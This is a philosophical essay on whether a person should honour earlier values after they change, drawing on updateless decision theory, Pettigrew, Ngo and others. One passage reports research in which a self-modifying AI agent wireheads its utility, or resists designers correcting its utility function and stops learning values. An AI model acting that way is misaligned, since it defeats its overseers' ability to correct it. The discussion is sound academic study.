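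Parfit (2001) doubts that past benefits are a good reason to keep a disposition that has become harmful. He finds the idea somewhat appealing for promises, since people who have gained from being trustworthy may think they should remain so when it becomes a burden. But he sees little sense in keeping a disposition to ignore threats out of loyalty, because it once saved your life, if it will now get you killed. The difference may be that a promise involves someone who trusted you. If so, the hitchhiker's reason to pay has more to do with the driver's trust than with the benefit of being rescued.

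McClennen's version of resolve requires the plan to be better for both the earlier and the later self than what would happen without it, which is possible even when their values conflict. The Russian's two selves both prefer a truce, so on McClennen's view the old man has a reason to keep his side of it. Mara's two selves share no such preference about her half of the inheritance, because every unit that goes to forests is wasted by her later standards.

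Michael Bratman designed his theory for people who waver. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch another. Bratman adds a no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts: if you stuck to the plan, you would be glad at the end of it, and if you abandoned the plan, you would regret doing so. The viewer meets both parts if he will later wish he had gone back to work.

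Mara meets neither requirement if her change of values lasts, because she would not be glad to have funded forests and would not regret having stopped. If her interest in medicine lasted only a month, she might meet both. The condition therefore favours whichever values she will hold when the plan is over. This is sensible for passing moods but troubling if a cult is about to change her permanently, though Bratman allows that regret can be misguided.

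Bratman has also proposed a more general requirement to follow through on intentions. In the version Nefsky and Tenenbaum quote in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, the requirement applies only if you have been confident all along that your grounds support the intention. It no longer applies to Mara once she stops thinking that the beauty of forests is a good enough reason to fund them.

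Nefsky and Tenenbaum also discuss Sarah Paul's suggestion that breaking a decision harms you indirectly by giving you evidence that your decisions don't settle what you will do. You may then find it harder to rely on them when you face temptation. They object that this gets people's reasons wrong. Someone who decided at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch eats it because it is delicious, not to protect the authority of his decisions. Even if Paul is right, the harm to Mara would be small. By dropping her plan after a real change of values, she would learn that her decisions last only as long as she believes in them, which is no reason to expect her to give in to every passing temptation.

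In Nefsky and Tenenbaum's own view, following through needs no special justification, because the person who acts is the same agent who freely formed the intention. But that agent can also freely revise it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one norm that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. Mara could satisfy this norm too if her plan was only to do some good with the money, since choosing a hospital would be one way to complete it.

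In an essay on negotiating with oneself, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that once you have changed your mind, cooperating with your earlier self is no longer comparable to cooperating with another person. This challenges the idea that Mara owes her earlier self cooperation, as people owe it to each other. For example, you decide to attend a conference in a beautiful city, but only because you plan to work in the evenings. When you arrive, you no longer think prudence is so important, and your friends are going to the beach.

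If your past self is like another person, it might be nice to return the favour she did you by letting you come into being, but fairness doesn't require it, because she never consulted you. Thoma compares her to a neighbour who harvests your field while you are napping. If your past self is you, you are cooperating with someone who has changed her mind. Thoma imagines a neighbour who helps you, but comes to despise you before you can repay her and no longer wants you near her. You have no reason to impose your help on her.

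Thoma's argument works well against a supposed debt to oneself, but Mara couldn't use it against another person who has kept his side of a deal and still wants to be paid.

### The hitchhiker whose values change on the way

Suppose a driver finds a passenger stranded in the desert. The trip would cost the driver 500, and the passenger promises to pay 1,000 on arrival. The driver believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the passenger's values will change on the way. He also knows that the passenger will pay if they don't. If changed passengers never pay, he expects to receive

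0.4 × 1,000 = 400,

which is less than the trip costs, so he drives off. If changed passengers always pay, he expects 1,000 and stops. This is the best practical argument for honouring deals across a change of values: people who do so are offered deals that others are not.

The driver can cover his costs even if passengers whose values have changed don't always pay. If they pay with probability q, he expects 1,000 × (0.4 + 0.6q), which covers his costs once q reaches one sixth. So the passenger could keep some exceptions, such as not paying if he has come to think the driver will spend the money on something monstrous. If the chance of a change were below one half, the driver would stop even for someone who never paid after changing.

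The passenger could also offer more money. A fare of 1,250, paid only if his values stay the same, is worth 0.4 × 1,250 = 500 to the driver, who then breaks even. A passenger who always pays would need to offer only 500. The average payment is the same, but in the first case it comes entirely from passengers whose values haven't changed. If the passenger has only 1,000, he cannot make the larger offer, and he will die in the desert unless the driver expects him to pay even if his values change.

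The argument gives the passenger a strong reason, while he is still in the desert, to become someone who pays, but it doesn't follow that paying is rational once he reaches the city. DiGiovanni accepts that it may be reasonable for an earlier self to convince herself that she should keep such commitments, but denies that the later self has a reason to keep them. The passenger can justify paying by his new values if he needs more lifts and drivers talk to each other, but if he will never need another lift, the argument gives him no further reason to pay after he arrives.

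But a person's values can change without all of them changing. Values include principles, and a passenger who has lost his religion or his love of money may still believe in paying people who have helped him. If he does, he will pay because of what he values now. The driver has to predict whether this principle will survive the journey, and many principles of honesty survive when a person's other values change. A person can judge entirely by her present values and still be a reliable partner if one of those values is keeping her word.

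The argument also applies only if someone predicted or relied on the later self's behaviour, and in the inheritance case nobody did. The case would be different if Leo could have insisted on an equal division and had accepted the coin toss only because he trusted Mara to share. He would then be like the driver, and Mara's willingness to share after her values changed would have affected what he was willing to risk.

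### Honouring earlier selves so that later ones honour you

Mara might instead honour her earlier self to support a practice of honouring earlier selves. One day she may care only about opera. If she sends some money to forests now, perhaps her future self will send some to hospitals. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) makes a similar suggestion about the toxin puzzle. A promise to yourself may be a weak reason to drink the toxin, but there is a forward-looking benefit in being someone who can trust your future selves to carry out earlier resolutions.

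To estimate how much influence Mara would need, suppose that Leo is not involved and that she has 100 now and will receive another 100 in old age. She values the medical spending from each sum at the square root of the amount spent. By sending 50 to forests now, she would lose 10 − 7.07 = 2.93 in value. If her future self would otherwise give medicine nothing, a later gift of 50 to medicine would be worth 7.07 to her. Her sacrifice is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that gift by more than 2.93 ÷ 7.07, or about 41 percentage points. If she gives 10 now in the hope of 10 later, the loss is 0.51 and the possible gain is 3.16, so an increase of about 16 points would be enough. If every unit of medical spending were worth the same to her, even certain repayment would only let her break even.

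On these figures, small tributes do better than equal shares, but even 16 points is a lot to expect. The opera lover will inherit the benefits of anything Mara does now, and she can keep them without giving hospitals anything. She may continue the practice out of habit, or because she hopes a still later self will treat her the same way. But if she knows her values will not change again, she has nothing to gain from continuing it. If her earlier selves foresee this, they have less reason to take part.

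Mara would also have to decide which earlier selves deserve this treatment. Hardly anyone thinks a former racist should set aside money for racist causes. But if Mara may ignore any earlier self whose values she considers badly mistaken, the opera lover may ignore Mara on the same grounds. The practice would then protect Mara only if her later selves think her values were harmless or respectable.

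The comparison with wills makes the case for honouring an earlier self's wishes look stronger than it is. People have more reason to save and to build things that outlast them if they expect others to respect their wishes after they die. They form this expectation by seeing how courts and families treat the wishes of the dead, so each will that a court enforces can influence the choices of the living. When Mara honours a private wish of her earlier self, she can usually influence only her own future self.

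An earlier self can, however, rely on a later one much as the driver relies on his passenger. Suppose a young woman could give all her savings to forests today, but keeps them invested because she trusts herself to give a larger sum at fifty. By then she cares only about medicine. She has the money only because her younger self trusted her. If her younger self had expected this change, she would have given the money away at once. Thoma's comparison with the napping neighbour fits this case less well, because the younger woman gave up a chance to act on her own values, which is more than an unrequested favour. If the older woman no longer cares about keeping faith with her younger self, time-slice rationality still gives her no reason to give anything to forests. But unlike Mara, whose earlier self never had the inheritance to give away, she would be taking advantage of her younger self's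 trust.

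## Going back to an earlier standpoint: beliefs, values or both

Updateless decision theory is the main alternative to judging from your present standpoint. Its followers judge as if they were back at an earlier standpoint, before they knew which situation they were in. They can go back to their earlier information, their earlier values or both.

In the usual formulations, the agent returns only to its earlier information and keeps one utility function throughout, so it makes no difference whether we refer to its original utility function or its present one. It can make a large difference for people, because their values can change.

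LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a response to people "having conflicting desires over time", such as those who give too much weight to rewards that are close. Suppose a man values a payment at its amount divided by one plus the number of days until he gets it. Thirty days ahead, 100 dollars is worth 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23 to him, and 150 dollars a day later is worth 150 ÷ 32 = 4.69, so he prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, 100 dollars is worth 100 and 150 dollars tomorrow is worth only 75, so he takes the 100. He has learned nothing in the meantime except that the days have passed, and setting aside new information wouldn't change his mind. To keep to his plan, he has to weigh the two payments as he did a month ago.

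In the inheritance case, Mara can go back on information, on values, on both or on neither:

| | Today's values | Earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's information** | 100 medicine (hindsight reading) | 100 wilderness |
| **Information from before the toss** | 50 medicine, 50 music (new-values reading) | 50 wilderness, 50 music (old-values reading) |

The one combination without a name is earlier values with today's information, which honours Mara's earlier self and ignores Leo.

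### Freezing values or rewinding them

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, until it cares only about itself. Dai offers this as one possible account of human selfishness. He doubts that people are born with a fixed utility function that singles them out, because no one is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

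This agent refuses to pay in Nesov's game. Once it has seen tails, it no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen heads, so the 10,000 dollars is worth nothing to it. If it goes back on information alone and gives heads a probability of one half again, paying still scores only

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50,

while refusing scores 0. It will pay only if it also goes back to the values it had before the toss. In this case, then, the choice between old and new values decides whether there was a deal worth making at all.

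Dai gives a simpler example in the discussion of his post. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, a selfish chooser gives her an expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units and a generous one gives her 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she hopes the chooser will be generous. After the copying, the chooser cares only about its own pleasure and takes the 1 unit.

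An agent that notices such a shift can *freeze* its values, making the present ones permanent, or *rewind* them to what they were before the shift. A chooser who freezes takes the 1 unit, and one who rewinds gives away the 2. Dai expects an AI with shifting values to freeze them, because it would decide by its present values, and keeping those serves them best. A human might instead decide that the shift was a mistake and undo it. Someone who rewound to before her first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai adds that people might reasonably do neither if they value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien, and he leaves the question open.

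Rewinding is attractive in the copying example partly because the egoist's earlier values treated both copies alike. But Mara's earlier devotion to wilderness was as one-sided as her current devotion to medicine, so she would need a reason other than impartiality to rewind.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a result that supports Dai's expectation about AIs. Their model agent can rewrite its own utility function at every step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so it values a future at

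u(now) + γ × u(next step) + γ² × u(the step after) + …

The agent's behaviour depends on which utility function it uses in these terms. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the function it will have at that step. A *realistic* agent scores every step by the function it has now, and correctly predicts that its later choices will follow whatever function it gives itself.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays properly, but would average 0.1 if it stopped trying. Playing properly is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it expects 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 from doing so. The realistic agent foresees that using the bug would make it stop trying to win, which is worth only 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 by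 its current utility function, so it leaves that function alone. Everitt and colleagues show more generally that making itself permanently satisfied is always an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, whereas a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only changes that leave its later behaviour optimal by its original utility function.

The result explains why the earlier Mara, if she had foreseen that her values would change, would have wanted a contract that named wilderness. But it gives the later Mara no reason to return to her earlier standpoint, because if she too judges the future by her current utility function, she will protect medicine. The model also covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, and Mara did not choose hers.

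Freezing one's values isn't always good either. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly specified utility function. If they had built it to learn its values gradually, it would want to modify itself to stop learning them. A girl who froze her values at fifteen would similarly risk keeping values that needed correction.

An agent can also be neutral about changes in its values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that maximises one utility function before a planned transition and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or causing the transition. People seem to resemble this agent on some matters and the realistic agent on others. In Pettigrew's examples, you don't mind losing your taste for water parks, but you want to protect your views on immigration from your future self.

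*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to agents that follow versions of updateless decision theory, and sketches basic results on when they keep their properties over time. But we can know which properties an agent would preserve without knowing what it should do after it has lost them.

### Meacham's two formulas

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) gives two versions of the rule about commitments, which differ in exactly this respect. The paper starts from a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve, faster and faster, within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece makes the difference between taking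 finitely many and infinitely many, so each one seems worth taking. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she could stop after a hundred pieces and get almost 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory that guided her choices. Meacham calls the general idea the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against it. Meacham rejects this. Omniscience would be useful too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Eve could also do well without any power to bind herself, by following a rule that tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham's first formula for such a rule scores a strategy S as

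Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, *ic* stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, given the strategy, and *iu* for her initial utilities. This is the old-values reading. The second formula uses the agent's present utilities, together with her present estimate of what her initial beliefs were, which makes it a new-values reading. It depends only on her present state of mind, so even a defender of time-slice rationality could accept it without giving the past any authority of its own.

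The Binding Principle doesn't specify whether desires stay fixed, but the arguments around it mostly assume that they do. Meacham's test of whether a decision theory would recommend itself covers only agents with "static utilities". It leaves out, for example, an agent who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. She would now rather spend her life promoting happiness than following ordinary decision theory, under which she will collect money once her values change. Meacham doesn't count this against the theory, because the agent's later choices serve different utilities.

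Yet the two formulas have different implications for this woman. Under the first, she must promote happiness long after she has stopped caring about it, while under the second she may collect money. Eve's case can't show which formula is better, because she wants the same things throughout. The power to bind herself also leaves Eve better off by standards she never gives up, whereas the lover of happiness would use it to get what she wants now by frustrating the lover of money she will become.

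### A policy that takes values as an input

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned the practice of returning to earlier information while keeping present values. He starts from a three-step version of updateless decision theory. The agent returns to an earlier state of information, briefly looks for the policy that would best serve its utility function given what it expected then, and applies that policy to its present situation. At the earlier standpoint the agent has less information and less time to think, but it still has its present utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, and asks how an agent that goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is could know what it cares about.

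Ngo's first remedy is to make the utility function an input to the policy. An ordinary policy P(Y) gives an action for each state of information Y, while Ngo's policy P(Y, U) gives an action for each combination of information Y and utility function U. Meacham's strategies already had this form, but Meacham scored them with a known utility function. No utility function is known at the earlier standpoint Ngo uses, so the policy has to do well under the many utility functions the agent might later have.

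There is no standard way to add these up, because doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Suppose that, from this standpoint, Mara is equally likely to end up loving wilderness or medicine, and she must divide 100 between them in advance. If she averages √(money for wilderness) and √(money for medicine), the best division is 50 to each. If she doubles the medicine function before averaging, the best division is 20 for wilderness and 80 for medicine. Neither set of preferences determines which scale is right. The same difficulty arises for Paul Christiano's suggestion, which is to go back to near-ignorance of one's own values and serve a mixture of the values one might have.

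Ngo then tried having an agent at the earlier standpoint also choose V, a rule that assigns a utility function to each state of information and makes the functions comparable. The agent would look for the pair of P and V that scored best by the functions V assigned. Ngo quickly withdrew this idea without explaining why, but the example of the chess-playing agent suggests a reason. Anyone free to choose both the policy and the standard for judging it could choose a standard by which every outcome is perfect.

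So Ngo retreats to an earlier set of preferences, U′, which includes preferences about how one's values should evolve. The agent chooses P and V to satisfy U′, so it may find that it ought to change its present utility function. Ngo admits that this seems "kinda wacky", but he doubts that it is any stranger than finding that one ought to change one's policy. People got their values from somewhere, after all. He adds that this brings the theory closer to ethics.

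On this proposal, what Mara should do depends on what she used to think about changing her mind. Suppose that before the toss she thought she had an even chance of coming to love medicine, and consider only her own half of the money. If U′ values funding forests whatever she later loves, the policy "always fund forests" scores √50 ≈ 7.07 and "fund what you love by then" scores half of that, 3.54. If U′ instead values spending the money on whatever she has come to love through honest reflection, the scores are reversed. U′ could also assign value to spending on what she came to love while nursing her father, but not on what a cult led her to love.

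Ngo's final proposal is therefore a version of the old-values reading, with a fuller account of the old values. This is an improvement because it doesn't assume that the earlier Mara wanted forests to come first for ever. But many people have no settled view about how their values should change, and research on the end-of-history illusion suggests that they rarely expect enough change to form one. A later self who rejects U′ could also ask why the deal should be judged by U′.

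In another objection, one of Ngo's readers pointed out that the theory's developers had assumed an agent should keep one unchanging preference, separate from its knowledge. They meant going back to preserve that preference, and would have considered a "current" utility function that differed from it a bug. Ngo agrees that they assumed this but thinks the assumption is misleading. The reader is right that the theory works as intended if values never change, but that doesn't help someone whose values have already changed.

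Another reader saw nothing new in the proposal, because once V is fixed, its results are just another observation. An ordinary updateless agent can already maximise an unknown quantity U, which might turn out to come from dogs or apples. The reader thought this a poor model of real people, who build up their values slowly while their concepts also change, and warned that worlds in which such an agent cares about things that are easy to get would dominate its choices.

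For example, suppose an agent can turn one unit of material into ten lollipops or one paperclip. It has 100 units and must choose which factory to build before it finds out which product it will love. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will love lollipops and a 90 per cent chance that it will love paperclips. If it counts a lollipop for a lollipop lover as equal to a paperclip for a paperclip lover, the lollipop factory scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and the paperclip factory 0.9 × 100 = 90. It therefore builds the lollipop factory, even though it will probably love paperclips and have no use for lollipops.

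Ngo thinks results of this kind are acceptable and defends them with an example of a trade between two agents. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P it is the other way round. You love paperclips and find yourself in L. A lollipop lover tells you that, before it knew which world this was, it committed to giving paperclip lovers all its resources in P, provided they gave it all of theirs in L. It now wants your resources. Ngo says that, under updateless decision theory, you should hand them over.

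If each of you has 100 units, the ten-to-one rates apply and the worlds are equally likely, then without the trade you make 100 paperclips in L and 1,000 in P, an average of 550. With the trade you make none in L and 2,000 in P, an average of 1,000. So the trade looks good from the earlier standpoint, although honouring it in L means giving up 100 paperclips and getting nothing in return.

Ngo regards the two cases as basically equivalent, but in the trade each party keeps its values and expects to gain by their standard. In the factory case, an agent that turns out to love paperclips loses, and the total is higher only under an exchange rate that the agent may not accept. The trade therefore supports someone in Leo's position, who had something to offer in return, more than it supports Mara's earlier self.

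Ngo's critic replied that the answer depends on the probabilities one starts with, and that there is no privileged way to choose them. Someone who only maximises expected value must accept every bargain of this kind that raises it, even one that brings a benefit only in a world where 1 + 1 = 3. Ngo agrees that some must be refused. He writes that it would be "nuts" to give everything to a pain-maximiser just because pain is easier to produce than pleasure. He can fairly say that a few bad bargains don't discredit the others, but he gives no test for telling which ones are bad.

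Ngo ended up suspicious of the whole idea of returning to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments, more than he was attached to his new version of the theory. He compares a commitment to a part of the mind that still influences decisions but no longer learns. A child frightened into conformity may keep obeying as an adult, when she has better options. Such fixed responses can be useful, since people are less likely to mistreat someone known to become furious, but they were formed too early to take account of better alternatives. Pettigrew's host, who gives away her ornament because her family punished her for wanting things, shows how badly an early commitment can guide someone.

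### How far back to go

Anyone who returns to an earlier standpoint has to decide how far back to go. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith asks whether you should go back to your childhood, or to before your birth, as a soul about to enter some unknown world. It is unclear whether that soul would know basic logic, or how likely it would think it was to be born as a square circle. If you go back to childhood instead, and you belonged then to a strange religion you have since rejected, you would hardly want to keep the commitments you would have made. You could imagine a child who knew everything, but she would also know how the coin landed, so you would have to decide what to make her forget.

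Even a definite standpoint may not settle which policy to adopt. The hitchhiker might have wanted to commit to paying the driver. But if he went back far enough, Carlsmith suggests, he might have wanted to commit to refusing the lift, to discourage his younger self from reckless trips into the desert.

Carlsmith is mainly discussing information, but values raise the same problem. If Mara loved horses at ten and wilderness at thirty, "go back to your earlier values" could mean either. For the inheritance, she could use the values she had just before the toss, when Leo would have been bargaining with her. This is sensible whenever a hypothetical deal has a natural date. But the date may be an accident. If the lawyers had held the toss a year later, Mara might already have loved medicine, and it would be odd if whether forests had a claim to 50 depended on the lawyers' schedule.

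One participant in the discussion of Ngo's proposal recommends going back only a little way, partly because other people need to be able to work out what policy you will follow. This suggests stopping at the standpoint the other party relied on. For the hitchhiker, that is the standpoint in the desert, where the driver made his prediction. This approach doesn't settle Mara's case, because nobody relied on her.

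There is a better reason to return to one's earlier information than to one's earlier values. Mara sets aside the result of the toss so that her luck does not decide what she owes Leo. She can do this while keeping everything else she knows, including what she has learned about rivers and hospitals. She can also keep her present values, unless they would have made her want a different deal, as when she comes to hate music. In that case, Leo has an interest in her returning to her old values.

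### Insurance that comes too late

*Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) argues against honouring deals that you could only have made before you existed. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot affect each other, each acting on what it can work out about the other. Armstrong agrees that an agent who thinks about Nesov's game in advance should become someone who pays, because paying is profitable on average. But an agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has been lucky, and Armstrong sees no profit in undoing that luck.

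An agent can usually prepare for such games early, but not before it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different values that you consider stupid. Should you do anything to serve those values? A deal between the two possible versions of you might have insured both of them. But you have had your actual values since you began to exist, so serving the other values would only insure you against something that can no longer happen.

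Armstrong writes about agents who might never have existed, but his argument also raises a problem for the new-values reading. Mara existed before the toss but did not yet love medicine, so the deal she would have made with today's values insures against a risk she never faced while holding them. The old-values reading avoids this problem, because the earlier Mara did face the risk. But the later Mara wouldn't profit under that reading either, since her half would go to forests.

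A follower of updateless decision theory can reject Armstrong's demand for profit. Someone who first hears of the game after the coin lands tails, and still pays Omega, already accepts a loss that brings her nothing. The two sides disagree about whether a deal can give you a reason to act if you never stood to gain from committing to it.

Armstrong allows several exceptions. One is that you might be unsure whether you are a simulation. Suppose that, if Leo had won, he would have simulated Mara with her present love of medicine, let her believe that she had won, and shared the money only if she agreed to share. When someone asks Mara to share, she can't tell whether she is that simulation. If she is, agreeing brings 50 to real hospitals, worth 7.07 to her. If she is the real winner, agreeing costs her 2.93. She should agree if the chance that she is the simulation is above

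2.93 ÷ (2.93 + 7.07) = 0.293,

or about 29 per cent, provided she cares about hospitals outside the simulation. If she knows she is real, this reason disappears.

Mara could also gain from sharing if a large network of agents enforced such deals. Finally, Armstrong considers modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If it is true, and Mara cares about hospitals in a world where Leo won, she may have a reason to trade with him across worlds. Each of these exceptions gives her something to gain by her present values, so none of them supports the idea that she owes anything to values she has lost.

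### Commitment theory and open-minded updatelessness

Schmied avoids some of these disputes by separating "commitment theory" from decision theory. Decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how we should make our future selves act irrationally. The motive is loyalty to one's past self, which Schmied compares to getting up early because you told yourself to the night before, even though you don't feel like it. The separation makes paying the driver easier to understand, since the hitchhiker can pay after reaching the city without believing that it is rational to do so.

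But a promise to do whatever "would have been good" to commit to does not specify whose values determine what is good. Schmied remarks that "we can figure out the details later". The story of the man who burns to death suggests that the old values do, because he tries to work out what his past self would have valued. He decides that no amount of cleaning could be good enough to outweigh burning, and that he used to be a fool, but he immediately takes this back. If he had meant it, he would have been in Mara's position, and Schmied doesn't discuss what he should do then.

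Schmied's commitment also depends on a psychological attachment, and a change of values can destroy it. If Mara no longer cares about loyalty to her past self, she has lost the motive the theory relies on. One of Schmied's readers also suggested that the commitment would cover only what a person learns after making it. If so, it couldn't help someone who first hears of the idea after both the toss and the change in her values.

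*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, deals with a different problem, that people fail to think of important possibilities when they commit themselves. In its example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict what she will do. If she is sure to keep going, an ordinary predictor swerves, and she scores 0. If she swerves while the other driver keeps going, she scores −1, and if they crash, she scores −10. She therefore commits to keep going whatever happens. Then the other driver doesn't swerve, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

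A *closed-minded* Alice ignores this thought and sticks to her plan, whereas an *open-minded* Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is p, a policy of keeping going scores −10p and a policy of swerving when the other driver keeps going scores −1, so she should swerve if p is above one tenth. She is still updateless, because she doesn't treat the fact that this driver has kept going as a reason to raise p. However, an ordinary predictor can exploit her by keeping going to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues accept this because they think it is worse to follow a plan that leaves out an important possibility.

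Open-mindedness would also let Mara redirect her money from the useless river projects to clinics, even if her earlier self had never considered that the projects might fail.

Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. The obvious extension is the new-values reading, on which Mara follows the policy she should have chosen at the outset, judged by her present values. But the argument for open-mindedness doesn't carry over easily. *Open-minded updatelessness* explains that an agent who commits herself knows she has not thought of everything, and so defers to what she will think when she is more aware. The earlier Mara could defer to her later self about rivers for this reason, but she would need a further reason to defer about whether forests matter.

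Macé and colleagues recognise a related danger. An agent might choose to close its mind if it believed that staying open-minded could give it preferences it does not now endorse. For instance, the earlier Mara might have wanted to close her mind if she had known that a cult would recruit her. But if she had foreseen only that her values would change, not how, she might also have shut out a change she would have welcomed.

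## Sharing the outcome between earlier and later values

Under the old-values reading, all of Mara's half of the inheritance, 50, goes to wilderness, and under the new-values reading, all of it goes to medicine. She could also divide it between the two. People who disagree about how to spend shared money often compromise, and some philosophers think a person can settle a conflict between her earlier and later values in the same way. She would then have to decide how large each share should be.

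### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole group, and later hands the job to the next self. To assess an option, she lists the ways things might turn out, including the ways her own values might develop. She scores each possibility with a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves in that possibility assign to it. She then multiplies each score by her present estimate of its probability and adds up the results. In symbols, the value of an option a is

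V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)],

where P(s | a) is her present degree of belief that s will come about if she chooses a, U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of her successive selves in s, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1.

Mara averages her selves' utilities but not their beliefs. All her selves want true beliefs, and her current beliefs already take account of what her past selves knew. Her past selves therefore couldn't complain if she relied on her current best estimate, though they could if she considered only her current utilities. If she has learned that river projects prevent no illness, she should use that knowledge on behalf of all her selves, however much weight she gives the earlier ones.

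Pettigrew assigns numbers to Aneri's choice between conservation and the police. Her past and present selves value a police career at 3 and a conservation career at 5. If she joins the police, her future self will value police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change, so she will still value that career at 5. Police work therefore has the higher weighted average if her future self gets more than two sevenths of the total weight, because the gain of 5 for that self then outweighs the loss of 2 for her past and present selves.

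Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a group shouldn't adopt a compromise if another would be closer to every member's view. Suppose Omar values the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, Pepijn values them at 8 and 9, and Quentin values them at 6 and 3. A group valuation of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a poor compromise, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three members' valuations. Pettigrew proves that such an improvement is always possible when the group's valuation isn't a weighted average of its members' valuations, and never possible when it is. However, an average that gives one member all the weight also meets this standard, so the argument can't show that Mara's earlier self should get any weight.

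To apply the formula to Mara's 50, let a be the weight on her old values and 1 − a the weight on her new ones. If wilderness receives w, the average is

a × √w + (1 − a) × √(50 − w),

which is highest when w = 50a² ÷ (a² + (1 − a)²).

| Weight on old values | Wilderness receives | Wilderness receives if the medicine utility is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 15.4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

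Because of the squares, a self with a fifth of the weight gets much less than a fifth of the money. If each unit of money were worth as much as the one before, for both causes, the formula would give all 50 to the cause with more weight, unless the weights were exactly equal.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The last column of the table shows the same problem of scale that Ngo's proposal had. At equal weights, doubling the medicine utility cuts the money for wilderness from 25 to 10, even though the later Mara's preferences stay the same. She needs some way to compare how strongly her different selves want something.

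One proposal is to assign a utility of 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew rejects this because a person could then change how much an ordinary pleasure counts just by imagining better or worse outcomes. If Michael keeps imagining worse tortures, each one becomes his new zero, and the utility of a lemon ice cream rises. Similarly, if the later Mara imagined a cure for every disease, 50 for a hospital would fall further below her best outcome and count for less against 50 for forests.

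A second proposal relies on things a person values equally before and after the change. If Aneri likes chocolate ice cream as much as she ever did, perhaps we can use that to match her earlier and later utility scales. But Pettigrew points out that she only ever gets ice cream as part of a life in the police or in conservation, and her valuation of both lives has changed. At most, the ice cream still adds as much to a life as it used to. That matches the units of the two scales but not their zero points, and Aneri needs both. Suppose she gives her present and future selves equal weight. Police work then averages 6.5 and conservation 5. If we subtract 4 from all the utilities of her future police self, which leaves that self's preferences unchanged, police work averages 4.5 and she should choose conservation. Conservation still averages 5 because the police self never exists in that future.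 Mara needs only the unit, because the same two selves are involved however she divides the money.

Pettigrew's own method is to compare changes in value. Looking back, Mara might judge that the value she places on giving 50 to hospitals has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between giving 50 to forests and giving nothing. That difference was 7.07, and she used to value hospital money at zero, so 50 for hospitals is now worth 7.07 to her on the old scale. With equal weights, forests then get 25. If she judges that the rise was twice as large, forests get 10. Two judgements of this kind would also fix the zero point.

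People do make such comparisons, as when someone says she loves her work now more than she ever loved the piano. But the later Mara makes the comparison alone, and she has to rely on memory for a love she no longer feels. If she remembers that love as weaker than it was, her earlier self loses money and cannot object.

### Whether lost desires count at all

Mara also has to choose the weights, and many philosophers would give her earlier self none. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls that when he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, whatever his older self might prefer. A plan to have ice cream on Friday, by contrast, usually lapses if you have lost your appetite by then. The older Parfit no longer wanted to be a poet, and he asked whether his earlier desire still gave him a reason to write.

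Parfit thought we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, argues that Parfit need not conclude from this that what happens to our projects after we die doesn't matter, because that inference relies on an ambiguity. Luper also doubts Parfit's case for the original claim. Richard Brandt, however, thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do for himself partly by what he wanted ten years ago.

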